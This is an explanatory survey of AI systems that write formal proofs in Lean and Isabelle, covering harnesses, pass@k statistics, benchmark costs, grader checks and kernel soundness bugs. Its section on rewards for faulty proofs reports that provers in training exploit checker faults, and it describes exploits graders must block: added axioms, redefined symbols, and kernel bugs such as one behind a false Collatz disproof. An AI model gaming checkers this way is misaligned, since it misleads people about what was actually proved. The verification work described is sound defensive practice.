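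Some models can also repair a failed proof. Goedel-Prover-V2 has a self-correction mode in which it reads Lean's error messages and revises its proof, for three rounds including the first draft. Leang and colleagues argue that repair works well when attempts are few, but that later rounds often keep a logical error from the first draft, which starting over avoids.

### A sketch with gaps

Draft, Sketch, and Prove, which Albert Jiang, Sean Welleck and colleagues introduced for Isabelle in 2022, divides the work between a language model and older automatic tools. First, a person or a model drafts an informal proof. A model then turns the draft into an Isar proof that states the main steps but leaves their justifications open. Finally, automatic tools, above all Sledgehammer, try to fill each gap. A sketch for the even-numbers lemma could look like this, with `sorry` marking the gaps:

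```isabelle
proof -
  from assms(1) obtain a where ha: "m = 2 * a" sorry
  from assms(2) obtain b where hb: "n = 2 * b" sorry
  from ha hb have "m + n = 2 * (a + b)" sorry
  then show ?thesis sorry
qed
```

The model supplies the number a + b and the order of the steps, and the tools try to find the missing proofs. If they fill all four gaps, Isabelle checks the completed proof like any other. The method fails if the draft is wrong, or if a step is true but too large for the tools to prove. A sketch can also contain a false step, because Isabelle accepts any claim with `sorry` in place of its proof.

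*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea in Lean, but the language model fills the gaps itself and can write a new sketch for any of them. The model first tries to prove each goal directly, revising its attempt in response to Lean's errors. If that fails, it proposes lemmas and proves the goal assuming they hold. Lean checks this proof, and the lemmas become new goals. The system can reuse a proved lemma anywhere else in the search.

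Lean can confirm that the lemmas imply the goal, but not that they are easier to prove. LEAP therefore asks the model to review each set of lemmas before committing to them. The full system solved problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam competition in two runs, but without this review it failed in eight. In one failed run, the model unfolded the definitions in a goal and then folded them back, producing a "lemma" that matched the original goal word for word. The reduction was valid, and the system kept repeating these steps until its budget ran out.

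### Agents that edit, check and search

At each turn, an agent chooses an action, such as editing the proof file, testing a fragment or searching Mathlib for a theorem, and reads the result before choosing the next one. It can also combine the other methods, for instance by leaving `sorry` in a draft to see which goals remain.

The system in *h1* requires the model to submit its file after a set number of turns. If the check fails, another model call condenses the transcript into a list of proved lemmas and failed approaches, and the work continues from that list until the money runs out. Among the successful attempts, the longest took 95 hours, and the one with the most restarts had 1,123 summaries.

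Agents have their own failure modes. A model may declare a problem too hard and stop, so in h1 the software decides when to stop. A long transcript can also make the model perform worse. On 100 PutnamBench problems, Gemini 3 Flash solved 72 when it restarted from a fresh summary every ten turns, but only 60 when it restarted every 200. Lean can also run out of time checking a proof, as it did on all sixteen of h1's attempts at Erdős problem 125.

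### What pass@k measures

Because models answer differently each time, testers usually allow several attempts. For a single problem, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts produces an accepted proof. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The pass@k for a test set is the average over its problems.

Nobody knows p, so testers have to estimate pass@k from a sample. Suppose a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them succeed. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of the n attempts, and C(n − c, k) of these picks contain no success. The share of picks with at least one success is the usual estimate:

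pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With 32 attempts and 2 successes, this gives:

| k | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 30/32 | 6.25% |
| 8 | 1 − (24 × 23)/(32 × 31) | about 44% |
| 32 | 1 − 0 | 100% |

Putting p = 2/32 into the first formula is simpler, but the resulting estimates are too low on average. For k = 8, this method gives about 40%. The estimate in the last row is cruder than it looks, because when k equals n, the formula returns 100% for any problem with at least one success and 0% for the rest. If a problem's true success rate is 1 in 16, a model will fail all 32 attempts about 13% of the time and score zero on that problem.

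Models with the same low pass@1 can have very different patterns of success. One model might prove the same sixteenth of the problems every time and never prove the others, while another has a 1 in 16 chance of proving any problem on each attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 6.25%. With 32 attempts per problem, the first model still proves 6.25% of the problems, while the second proves about 87%.

The second model's high pass@32 means that it can write a correct proof of most of the problems within 32 attempts. This is valuable in Lean, where the checker quickly picks out the correct proof, but it would be much less useful for proofs in prose, because somebody would have to read all 32. The score doesn't show that the model can tell its good proofs from its bad ones, or that it would prove a similar theorem the next time somebody asked. When a short automatic tactic is enough to prove the theorem,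 the model may also have succeeded more by guessing the right command than by working out an argument.

Kung and colleagues report both kinds of figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro on Lean-IMO-Bench, their set of 60 Olympiad-style problems, half "Basic" and half "Advanced". When the model wrote whole proofs, it solved 6 of the 30 Basic problems (20.0%) within 128 attempts each. Only 4.6% of its attempts across the Basic set succeeded, but on the six problems it solved, about 23% did. It solved one Advanced problem, on which roughly 6% of its attempts succeeded. It failed all 128 attempts on each of the other 53 problems, so bad luck explains little of its low average.

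### When training only sharpens

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes its successful answers more probable. This can make the model more reliable on theorems it could already prove without enabling it to prove new ones.

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) tested this with an early DeepSeek prover and about 9,600 training theorems in Lean. They trained the prover with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared it with the original on 200 other theorems. The trained model was clearly better at up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse with several hundred. The researchers call this effect sharpening and trace it to a bias in GRPO, which tended to raise the probability of correct proofs that the model already wrote often and almost never raised that of the rarest ones.

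A new training recipe reduced the reward for a model's most common correct proofs. This improved results at large numbers of attempts but slightly worsened them when the model had only one or two. With 32 attempts per theorem, the original model proved 7,707 of the training theorems, a model trained with ordinary GRPO proved 7,860, and the best version of the new recipe proved 8,065. So sharpening is a fault of particular training recipes, not of reinforcement learning as such. The experiment used one fairly weak model whose answers stopped at 512 tokens, so the results may not carry over to current systems that reason for much longer.

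A higher pass@1 after reinforcement learning could mean only that the model has become more likely to produce proofs it could already find. To find out whether it can prove anything new, a tester has to give the original model many attempts as well.

### What more attempts buy

Leang and colleagues collected scores on the miniF2F test problems at different budgets. The number at the end of each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

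| Model | 32 attempts | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 82.4% | 88.9% (8,192 attempts) |
| Pythagoras-Prover-4B | 86.1% | 89.8% (2,048) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 88.1% | 92.2% (8,192) |
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B | 89.8% | 93.0% (2,048) |

The DeepSeek model solved 16 more of the 244 problems when given 256 times as many attempts, and the larger Pythagoras model solved eight more when given 64 times as many. Additional attempts help less and less because the remaining problems are ones the model almost never solves, along with any that are false as stated.

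These gains are still large enough to change which model appears stronger. At 32 attempts each, DeepSeek's model scores almost six points lower than Goedel's, but DeepSeek's best score (88.9%) is slightly higher than Goedel's score at 32 attempts (88.1%). The figures come from each group's own paper, so the versions of miniF2F may differ too.

### Attempts, tokens, time and money

Systems given the same number of attempts can do different amounts of work. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) describes a system that plans a set of lemmas, sends them to provers in parallel and revises the plan. It reports the result of the whole process as pass@1. According to *h1*, one such attempt allows up to 16 revisions of the plan, and one attempt by another system, AxProverBase, allows 50 rounds of work. A single whole proof from Pythagoras-Prover also counts as one attempt.

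Counting tokens is fairer, but it can change how the provers rank. Leang and colleagues compared Pythagoras-Prover, which starts every attempt from scratch, with Goedel-Prover-V2 in its self-correction mode. The token figures below are the average length of an attempt in the two largest runs multiplied by the number of attempts.

| System | Attempts per problem | Tokens written per problem | PutnamBench problems solved |
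|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras | 32 | 0.6 million | 48 |
| Goedel, self-correcting | 32 | 2.0 million | 57 |
| Pythagoras | 64 | 1.2 million | 59 |
| Goedel, self-correcting | 184 | 11.7 million | 86 |
| Pythagoras | 1,024 | 19.2 million | 88 |

When both models make 32 attempts, Goedel solves more problems than Pythagoras. But Pythagoras with 64 attempts solves slightly more problems than Goedel with 32 and writes far fewer tokens. In the two largest runs, Pythagoras solves two more problems than Goedel but writes over 60% more tokens.

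Each new token also takes more computation as the text grows, because the model takes all the preceding text into account. Leang and colleagues estimate the work of writing *a* tokens after an input of *m* tokens as *ma* + *a*(*a* + 1)/2. Self-correction involves long inputs, because the model rereads its failed proofs. By this measure, the two largest runs took about the same amount of work, 1.95 × 10¹¹ units for Goedel and 1.85 × 10¹¹ for Pythagoras. The formula ignores the size of the model, so it does not measure total computation.

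The time a system takes depends on how much of its work runs in parallel. Kung and colleagues compared three systems that had each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. LEAP needed 822 minutes in total, Axiom's prover 2,682, and Numina-Lean-Agent, which is built on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, 3,889. On problem A5, LEAP took 122 minutes and Axiom's prover took 518, but LEAP used slightly more tokens (10 million against 9.1 million). According to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the prover had solved only eight of the 12 problems by the end of the competition and finished the other four in the following days.

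The cost of a proof in money also depends on the provider's prices. According to *h1*, a token that a model writes can cost 100 times as much as one that it rereads from the provider's cache, so an agent that keeps working in the same context costs less than one would expect from its token count. The reported cost also depends on whether failed runs are counted. *Eureka* (2026) distinguishes the "all-in" cost of a problem, which covers every run up to the first accepted proof, from the cost of the successful run alone. With Claude Opus 4.7, h1 solved the 12 Putnam problems of 2025 for about $106 a problem with four attempts each. Another calculation, which allows up to six attempts but leaves out the failed ones, gives $29 a problem.

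An agent's pass@1 rises with its budget, so it is better treated as a curve than as a single number. On five open Erdős problems, a single long attempt by h1 succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, failures included. With three shorter attempts per problem, h1 needed $202 to match that rate, although repeated attempts reached higher success rates at larger budgets. An elaborate search procedure can also save money without solving more problems. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), a basic agent that alternates between writing and checking proofs solved the same nine open Erdős problems as a more elaborate system, but it cost more on the hardest ones.

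### How much the harness matters

The harness is the software around a model: its tools, the feedback it gets and the limits on its work. In *daVinci-Prover* (November 2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash a tool for searching Mathlib and changed nothing else. Its pass@1 rose from 19% to 29% on FATE-H, a set of hard problems in abstract and commutative algebra, but only from 90.2% to 91.3% on miniF2F. The larger gain on FATE-H makes sense because a proof in commutative algebra often depends on a particular library theorem, while the school competition problems in miniF2F mostly need algebra and a few standard inequalities.

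In *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface*, Viennot, Baudart and Lelarge (2026) found that a search tool in Rocq did not improve accuracy, although their agents used it heavily. They tested it on competition-style exercises, so their result is consistent with the small gain on miniF2F.

Other parts of the harness can matter even more. With the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a limit of $20 a problem, AxProverBase solved 18 of 100 PutnamBench problems and h1 solved 69. AxProverBase has the model rewrite the whole proof after each round of feedback, while h1 lets it make small edits to a file. In AxProverBase's runs, 42% of the failed checks stopped because the proof tried to load a part of the library that didn't exist. h1 prevents this error by loading all of Mathlib in advance. Counting such failures understates the model's mathematical ability.

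The harness can change which model appears stronger. Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in AxProverBase but better in h1 at the same budget. Viennot and colleagues found something similar on a Rocq version of miniF2F. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, proved 48% of the problems with their best tools. The much larger Claude Opus 4.8 proved 43% when it could only compile whole files, and 76% with the better tools. Each attempt was limited to 300 seconds, so faster tools also gave the models more chances to correct mistakes.

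Coding agents from different developers vary just as much. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 100 proofs about software. At the same nominal effort level, the model solved 93 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, and 67 in the open-source OpenCode.

LEAP shows most clearly how a harness builds on a model. All rows in this table are for Gemini 3.1 Pro on Lean-IMO-Bench.

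| Setting | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs, 128 attempts | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent, 2 attempts | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| LEAP without shared lemmas | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| LEAP, 2 attempts | 83.3% | 56.7% |

Feedback alone accounts for part of the improvement. When Kung and colleagues gave the model one attempt with up to 20 rounds of error messages, it solved 36.6% of the Basic problems, far more than in 128 separate attempts without feedback. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B fell from 10.0% to 6.6% with the same feedback, so a model trained to write proofs cannot necessarily use error messages.

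LEAP's remaining failures are concentrated in combinatorics and geometry. It solved every algebra and number theory problem in both sets, but only a quarter of the Advanced combinatorics problems and only one geometry problem in each set. Kung and colleagues attribute the geometry result to the difficulty of expressing Olympiad geometry in Lean.

The comparison does not control for the amount of computation, and two runs of LEAP involve a great many calls to the model. Still, the model wrote every plan, lemma and proof in all four rows. The harness supplied memory and error messages and kept the model working on the problem. The 20.0% in the first row is therefore a poor measure of what Gemini 3.1 Pro can prove, and the 83.3% in the last row is the combined result of the model and LEAP.

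The results were similar on the 2025 Putnam problems. This model solved none of the 12 in 128 whole-proof attempts, but it solved all 12 in LEAP and again in h1, for about $7 a problem.

### Sampling error and current scores

Even a perfectly matched comparison is uncertain when the test has few problems. If a model proves a share p of N problems, and the problems are a random sample from a larger set, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/N). For a score of 90% on the 244 miniF2F test problems, the standard error is about 1.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 94%.

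At 32 attempts, the larger Pythagoras model leads Goedel-Prover-V2-32B by 1.7 points, or four problems. Both models were tested on the same problems, so the comparison depends on the problems that only one of them solved. Pythagoras might, for example, have solved eight that Goedel missed, and Goedel four that Pythagoras missed. Twelve tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 39% of the time, so a lead like this is weak evidence that one model is better.

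Scores on smaller tests are even less certain. LEAP solved 17 of the 30 Advanced problems, or 56.7%, with a standard error of nine percentage points. Its lead over Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 13, could easily be due to chance, but its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, which solved one, is unlikely to be. The standard error also leaves out variation between runs of the same model. The miniF2F problems are not a random sample of mathematics, since many are school-level exercises.

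Models can now solve nearly all the problems in both of the main test sets. Kripner and Straka cite a miniF2F score of 99.6% (243 of 244 problems) for ByteDance's Seed-Prover. This score must refer to a corrected version, because 13 of the original test problems were unprovable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reaches 95.9% with eight attempts in the daVinci-Prover harness. *h1* leaves out miniF2F because current models solve nearly all of it.

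PutnamBench took a little longer to solve. When Tsoukalas (2024) announced it on the Lean community's chat forum, the methods his team had tested could solve only 1 of its 640 Lean problems. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025) reports that the company's system had solved 500 of 660 problems as of 30 November 2025, for about $23 a problem. By 25 August 2026, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), the system had solved all 672 and ranked first on the leaderboard. The average cost had risen to $74 a problem because the last problems were expensive. The most expensive cost $1,469, and one proof took 37,061 calls to Lean.

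Aleph also found and fixed errors in 28 of the formal statements, and PutnamBench's maintainers accepted the corrections. Part of the rise to 100% therefore came from fixing the test. The score is also for the easier version of PutnamBench, in which the formal statement already contains the answer.

At least two other systems have since matched it. h1, using GPT-5.5, solved 670 problems in a single run each and the last two with extra attempts, at an overall cost of about $18 per problem. Lwin's system, using Claude Opus 5, solved all 672 for $4.72 each and typically had to compile a proof only seven times. Now that every problem has been solved, researchers can still use PutnamBench to compare systems by cost, but no longer by what they can prove. *h1* also reports results on a harder benchmark, FormalQualBench, which has 23 theorems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. The system's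 best result there is 14 theorems proved.

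## What an accepted proof guarantees

The scores in the last section all count accepted proofs. When Lean or Isabelle accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the system's axioms, provided the checker is sound and the tester ran it on the intended file. A checker is sound if it accepts only what follows from its axioms. An unsound checker might accept a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, that proof could then be used to get every theorem in a test accepted.

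The guarantee covers one formal statement, which may not be the right one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that it does not extend to a prose proof of the same theorem. An AI system that translates a prose proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, and it can change the argument to achieve this. Their main example is OpenAI's proof, announced in September 2026, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the prose one. This mismatch does not refute the formal theorem, but it leaves the prose proof unchecked. In ordinary tests, too, the kernel does not check the prose reasoning behind a model's Lean code.

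### What a grader has to confirm

The model's file must compile, which rules out ordinary errors such as a misspelled theorem name. But a file can compile with gaps in it, because `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof, produces only a warning. Lean treats `sorry` as an axiom that proves anything, so a grader can find it, even in a minor lemma, by having Lean list the axioms the main theorem depends on.

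The same list shows whether the model added an axiom. Proofs in Mathlib normally use at most three axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians build new types by treating certain elements as equal, and `Classical.choice` is a form of the axiom of choice. Any other axiom needs an explanation, since a model could declare the theorem as an axiom and cite it.

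The grader must also confirm that the model proved the original statement. This requires comparing the definitions behind the statement as well as its text, because a file can change the meaning of a word or symbol before the theorem uses it.

Finally, the grader's own tools can contain mistakes. A May 2025 discussion on the Lean community's chat forum included a warning that Lean's command for listing axioms is user-interface code and may have bugs. Jason Rute proposed a separate tool that would compare a candidate proof with a reference version of the theorem, so that a tester could safely accept proofs from an untrusted agent.

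### Comparator and the lean-eval rules

Lean's developers have since built such a tool, called comparator, for a series of AI mathematics competitions. The tester writes a file named `Challenge`, which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. The model's file, `Solution`, repeats the theorem and proves it. According to the documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, the tool then works as follows:

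1. It compiles each file in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the resulting definitions and proof terms.
2. It checks that every definition used in the theorem's statement is the same in both exports.
3. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms on the tester's list.
4. It runs the exported solution through Lean's kernel and, if the tester asks for it, through nanoda, an independent kernel written in the programming language Rust.

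The sandbox is necessary because Lean is also a programming language, and compiling a file can run code that the file contains. That code could alter the `Challenge` file, so the tester must not compile the model's file beforehand.

Comparator's guarantee holds only if the sandbox works, the libraries that `Challenge` imports are trustworthy, and the kernel is correct. With nanoda switched on, only one of the two kernels has to be correct.

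The Lean project's own leaderboard, lean-eval, counts a solution only if it passes comparator. The organizers ignore whether a proof is readable or reusable, so a high rank is evidence that the proofs are correct, but little evidence of their style.

### The same checks in Isabelle

The command `isabelle build`, which compiles an Isabelle project, fails if a proof contains `sorry`, unless the `quick_and_dirty` option is on.

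Isabelle also allows oracles, pieces of code that create a theorem without deriving it from the rules of the logic. A developer might use one to accept an outside program's result without rebuilding its proof. The kernel records which oracles each theorem depends on, and the command `thm_oracles` lists them. The list also shows skipped proofs but not new axioms, so the tester has to look for axioms separately.

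Isabelle normally keeps no proof term for a second program to check, so testers usually rerun all the source files in a fresh process (a clean build), using a trusted copy of the statement and its definitions. Isabelle can also record proof terms on request. Researchers have written and verified a checker for these terms, although the verification does not cover the mechanism for defining new constants.

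### Rewards for faulty proofs

These precautions matter most in reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for each accepted proof. Provers in training have been rewarded because of faults in the checking setup, for example when the software failed to detect that a proof was incomplete. Training then reinforces exploiting these faults, and the success rate rises although the model has not become better at proving theorems.

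Graders have responded by forbidding methods that could let a model avoid the work of proving a theorem. In the daVinci-Prover tests, Zhu and colleagues reject every proof that introduces an axiom or a local instance. An instance defines what a symbol such as ≤ means for a particular type, so a new one can change a statement's meaning without changing its text. They also exclude `native_decide`, a tactic that runs a compiled program to settle a question and records the answer as an axiom. The tactic is fast, but its result depends on Lean's compiler, which is much larger than the kernel. Their software ends a run successfully only if the theorem, with all its notation resolved, matches the original.

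An agent could in principle also look for a bug in the kernel itself. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) calls this concern theoretical. As of December 2026, Breitner, who develops Lean, had not seen an agent try this without being told to. But such bugs exist, and one became public in July 2026.

### The Lean kernel bug of July 2026

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

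The disproof was false. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) recounts that Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug on July 28. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released a corrected version the same day.

The bug was in the code for nested inductive types. An inductive type is one that an author defines by listing the ways to build its members, for example:

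```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

This definition makes a tree out of a list of smaller trees. It is nested because `Tree` occurs inside another type, `List`. To handle it, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, in effect a special kind of list for trees. The problem arose with types that have a phantom parameter, one that appears in the type's name but in none of the data its members contain. The auxiliary type omitted this parameter, so the kernel never checked it. An expression of the wrong type could go undetected there and lead to a proof of `False`.

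Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the front end, which translates source code into terms, checks the parameter before the kernel does. Only a program that sent a definition directly to the kernel could exploit it. A mathematician was therefore very unlikely to prove something false by accident, but the bug was a real risk for a grader checking proofs that might be dishonest. Lean's 2026 release notes confirm that the exploit worked even with comparator.

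That made it more serious than a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol and Lean's developers fixed on July 22. According to the Lean notes for that release, an attacker could use Hulin's bug only by running code in the same process as the kernel. Comparator was safe because it passes the kernel an exported proof instead.

Nanoda did not have the bug in Lean's kernel, but its old version had an unrelated one, which its developers had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. The Collatz proof was built to pass both checkers. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. A second checker adds little protection if the relevant code was copied from the first. For example, another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code.

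Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He considers stored proof terms a waste of memory and criticizes Lean's design for putting too much into the kernel. Isabelle constructs its recursive data types from a few basic principles, outside the kernel, so a mistake in that code cannot produce a false theorem.

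His point about design fits this bug well, but his doubts about independent checkers soon looked weaker. Within days, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught every one. According to Lean's later release notes, some kernel bugs affect comparator unless the tester also runs an external checker such as nanoda. The public web version of comparator now runs one by default.

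The Collatz disproof is the only proof de Moura reports as relying on the bug. That autumn, a new kind of checker provided stronger evidence that established mathematics was unaffected.

### Hales's assessment and the verified kernels

Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest packing of spheres, and the formal proof took about 20 work-years. His October 2026 essay on whether Lean is reliable begins with Lean's logic. He explains that type theory arose as one of two answers to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. Set theory, the other answer, avoids the paradox with axioms that restrict which sets can be formed, while type theory makes the paradoxical definition a syntax error. Hales takes some reassurance from Werner's translations between set theory and type theory.

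Those translations make it unlikely that the logic contains a contradiction, but they cannot show that a program implements the logic correctly. The July bug was an error in the program, and de Moura stresses that it was not a flaw in the theory behind Lean.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), published six days after Hales's essay and without mentioning it, announced a checker that addresses both worries. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the checker, called con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision and proved it consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that all its types and terms can be interpreted as sets in a way that makes every theorem true. A contradiction has no such model, so con-leche can't accept one unless set theory is inconsistent.

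Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. That check is the best evidence that no proof in the library depended on the July bug or a similar one.

Some circularity remains, because Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof. A bug in the compiler used to build con-leche could also make its results wrong. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate the checker into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. An error would now have to get past two programs built with different compilers. Lean's new command `lake check --paranoid` runs both, along with nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel.

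### Isabelle's record

Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016) surveys four proof assistants, including Isabelle, and reports that all four, like virtually all others, had been unsound in some earlier version.

Several of Isabelle's problems came from interactions between definitions. Older versions accepted two definitions that look harmless separately. One defined a type T whose members were the truth values "true" and c, and the other defined c as the claim that T has two different members. If c is true, then T has only one member, so c is false. If c is false, then T has two members, so c is true. Current versions trace how definitions depend on one another through types as well as constants, and reject circular definitions like these.

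Isabelle's developers have never claimed that it is perfect. Kubota quotes a 2016 exchange in which Wenzel told users to rethink their work if it depended on a prover of this family being completely correct. But in his and Paulson's decades of experience, soundness bugs have done little damage. *Talk on Formal Verification* (Carneiro, 2016) quotes a message in which Paulson said he knew of nobody who had published a machine proof of a theorem that turned out to be false. In an earlier reply to Schmalz (2012), he recalled many pieces of work spoiled by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties, but none by a soundness bug.

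This record is good evidence for trusting accepted proofs from honest users, who rarely stumble on a bug and usually notice when they do. It is weaker evidence for trusting proofs from a model that is rewarded for every accepted proof and makes millions of attempts.

Paulson now says Isabelle has had few bugs, though more than HOL Light and HOL4, two related systems with smaller kernels, and far fewer than certain others. He gives no counts, which would be hard to compare. People have recently searched Lean's kernel with powerful AI models, and a system that is searched less thoroughly will have fewer known bugs. Isabelle's design is a better reason to trust it than a bug count, because it keeps much of the complicated code out of the kernel.

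### Compiling 13 million lines

A small test proof takes seconds to check. In 2026, AI systems began to produce formal proofs longer than Mathlib, and checking them became a serious task.

When Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines of Lean. He recounts in his Xena post that he tried to compile the code in a sandbox, since an AI-generated program could in theory delete his files, but his computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

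For comparison, *Isabelle*, by Nipkow, Paulson and colleagues, recommends eight cores and 16 to 32 gigabytes of memory for large projects. The difference is mostly due to the size of the Fermat proof, which is about five times as long as Mathlib.

Checking such a proof with a second kernel is harder still. De Moura wrote in October that the current method of exporting proofs to external checkers did not scale to projects this large. One project already exceeded 50 million lines, and he had seen proposals for libraries of more than a billion. He wants more compact export files and checkers that can examine a proof piece by piece. However, six checkers accepted a 17.4-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026).

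Few readers have a machine like the one Buzzard borrowed, so most have to rely on somebody else's report that a proof compiled. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this basically an appeal to authority. In his view, Lean mechanizes a careful reader's skepticism without giving the reader the conviction that comes from working through an argument. This is a fair complaint about mathematical understanding, but it has less force as an objection to using Lean for grading, because a grader needs to know only whether the proof is correct, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat the check.

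### Two more questions for a Lean proof

Buzzard recommends asking four questions before believing that a theorem "is checked in Lean": whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether the proof uses only the expected axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports what a website's owners found when they asked all four questions about their own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file. But two files no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean, and eight theorems in the others now depended on `Classical.choice`, which the site's published lists of axioms left out. In 13 cases, the site's description of a result went beyond what the file proved.

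The axioms a proof depends on can change between Lean releases. In one example, a theorem needed a routine fact about equality of natural numbers, which Lean 4.35 proved without the axiom of choice and Lean 4.36 proved with it. The change was harmless, because the theorem's meaning stayed the same and comparator's usual list of permitted axioms would have allowed both versions. Even so, a tester who wants repeatable results should record the Lean and Mathlib releases used.

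Buzzard wrote in November that for many of the papers OpenAI released in October, nobody had yet answered all four questions. He had no reason to expect that any would fail.

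## How prior exposure to the language affects scores

A rejected proof is harder to interpret than an accepted one because the model may have had no argument, or may have had a good one but written it in incorrect Lean. How often incorrect Lean causes the rejection depends partly on prior exposure, meaning how much of the language, its library and its proofs the model saw in training.

A model learns syntax from formal code, meaning the keywords, brackets and word order that Lean or Isabelle accepts. Small differences in fluency add up over a long proof. If a model makes a syntax error on 1% of its lines, independently of one another, about 61% of its 50-line proofs will have no syntax errors (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). At an error rate of 0.1%, about 95% will have none. Two models with these error rates could still know the same mathematics.

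A model also learns which theorems the library contains, what they are named and how they are stated. The even-numbers proof in Lean ends with `Nat.mul_add`, the distributive law. A model that knows the law but guesses the name `Nat.distribute` gets an error.

Finally, a model picks up habits of proof. People who prove inequalities in Lean often write something like this:

```lean
example (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
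  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

`nlinarith` is an automatic tactic for inequalities, and the hint in brackets states that (a − b)² is never negative. A model trained on hundreds of such lines will try one on a new inequality, and it will often work. Familiarity with the syntax, the library and common proof patterns can each raise a model's score even if its training data contained no test problems or solutions.

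### Can a prompt teach Lean?

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, argue that this dependence on exposure makes Lean a poor basis for comparing how well models reason in general. Their own benchmark uses a small logical language that they describe in the prompt, but they say Lean is too large to explain this way. Besides the type theory, the prompt would have to cover thousands of tactics and theorems, a module system, and the complicated rules by which Lean fills in what an author leaves out. In their view, a prompt can guide a model that already knows Lean but can't replace that knowledge, so even advanced models fail unless their training included a great deal of Lean.

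Another objection is that Lean problems reward stored mathematical knowledge. For example, someone who knows that a graph can be colored with two colors exactly when it has no odd-length cycle can answer a coloring question without working it out. Most Lean problems involve familiar objects for which such shortcuts exist.

If they are right, a low score in Lean could come from a model that reasons poorly or from one that reasons well but saw little Lean in training. A high score is less ambiguous, because a model has to both know the language and find an argument to earn it.

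An early experiment supports the claim that exposure matters. *Llemma* (2023) further trained Code Llama, a general model for writing programs, on mathematical papers, web pages and code, including formal proofs. With three examples in the prompt, the smaller Llemma model proved theorems in Lean 4 better than the original Code Llama and about as well as ReProver, a model trained specifically to predict tactics. But the extra training included a lot of ordinary mathematics, which may account for some of the improvement.

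The claim that strong reasoners fail without this exposure is harder to test, because the leading models of 2026 already know Lean. General models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 have solved all of PutnamBench inside good harnesses, so comparisons between such models no longer depend on which of them can write Lean at all. These results don't refute Arkoudas and Batzoglou, since both models have surely read plenty of Lean.

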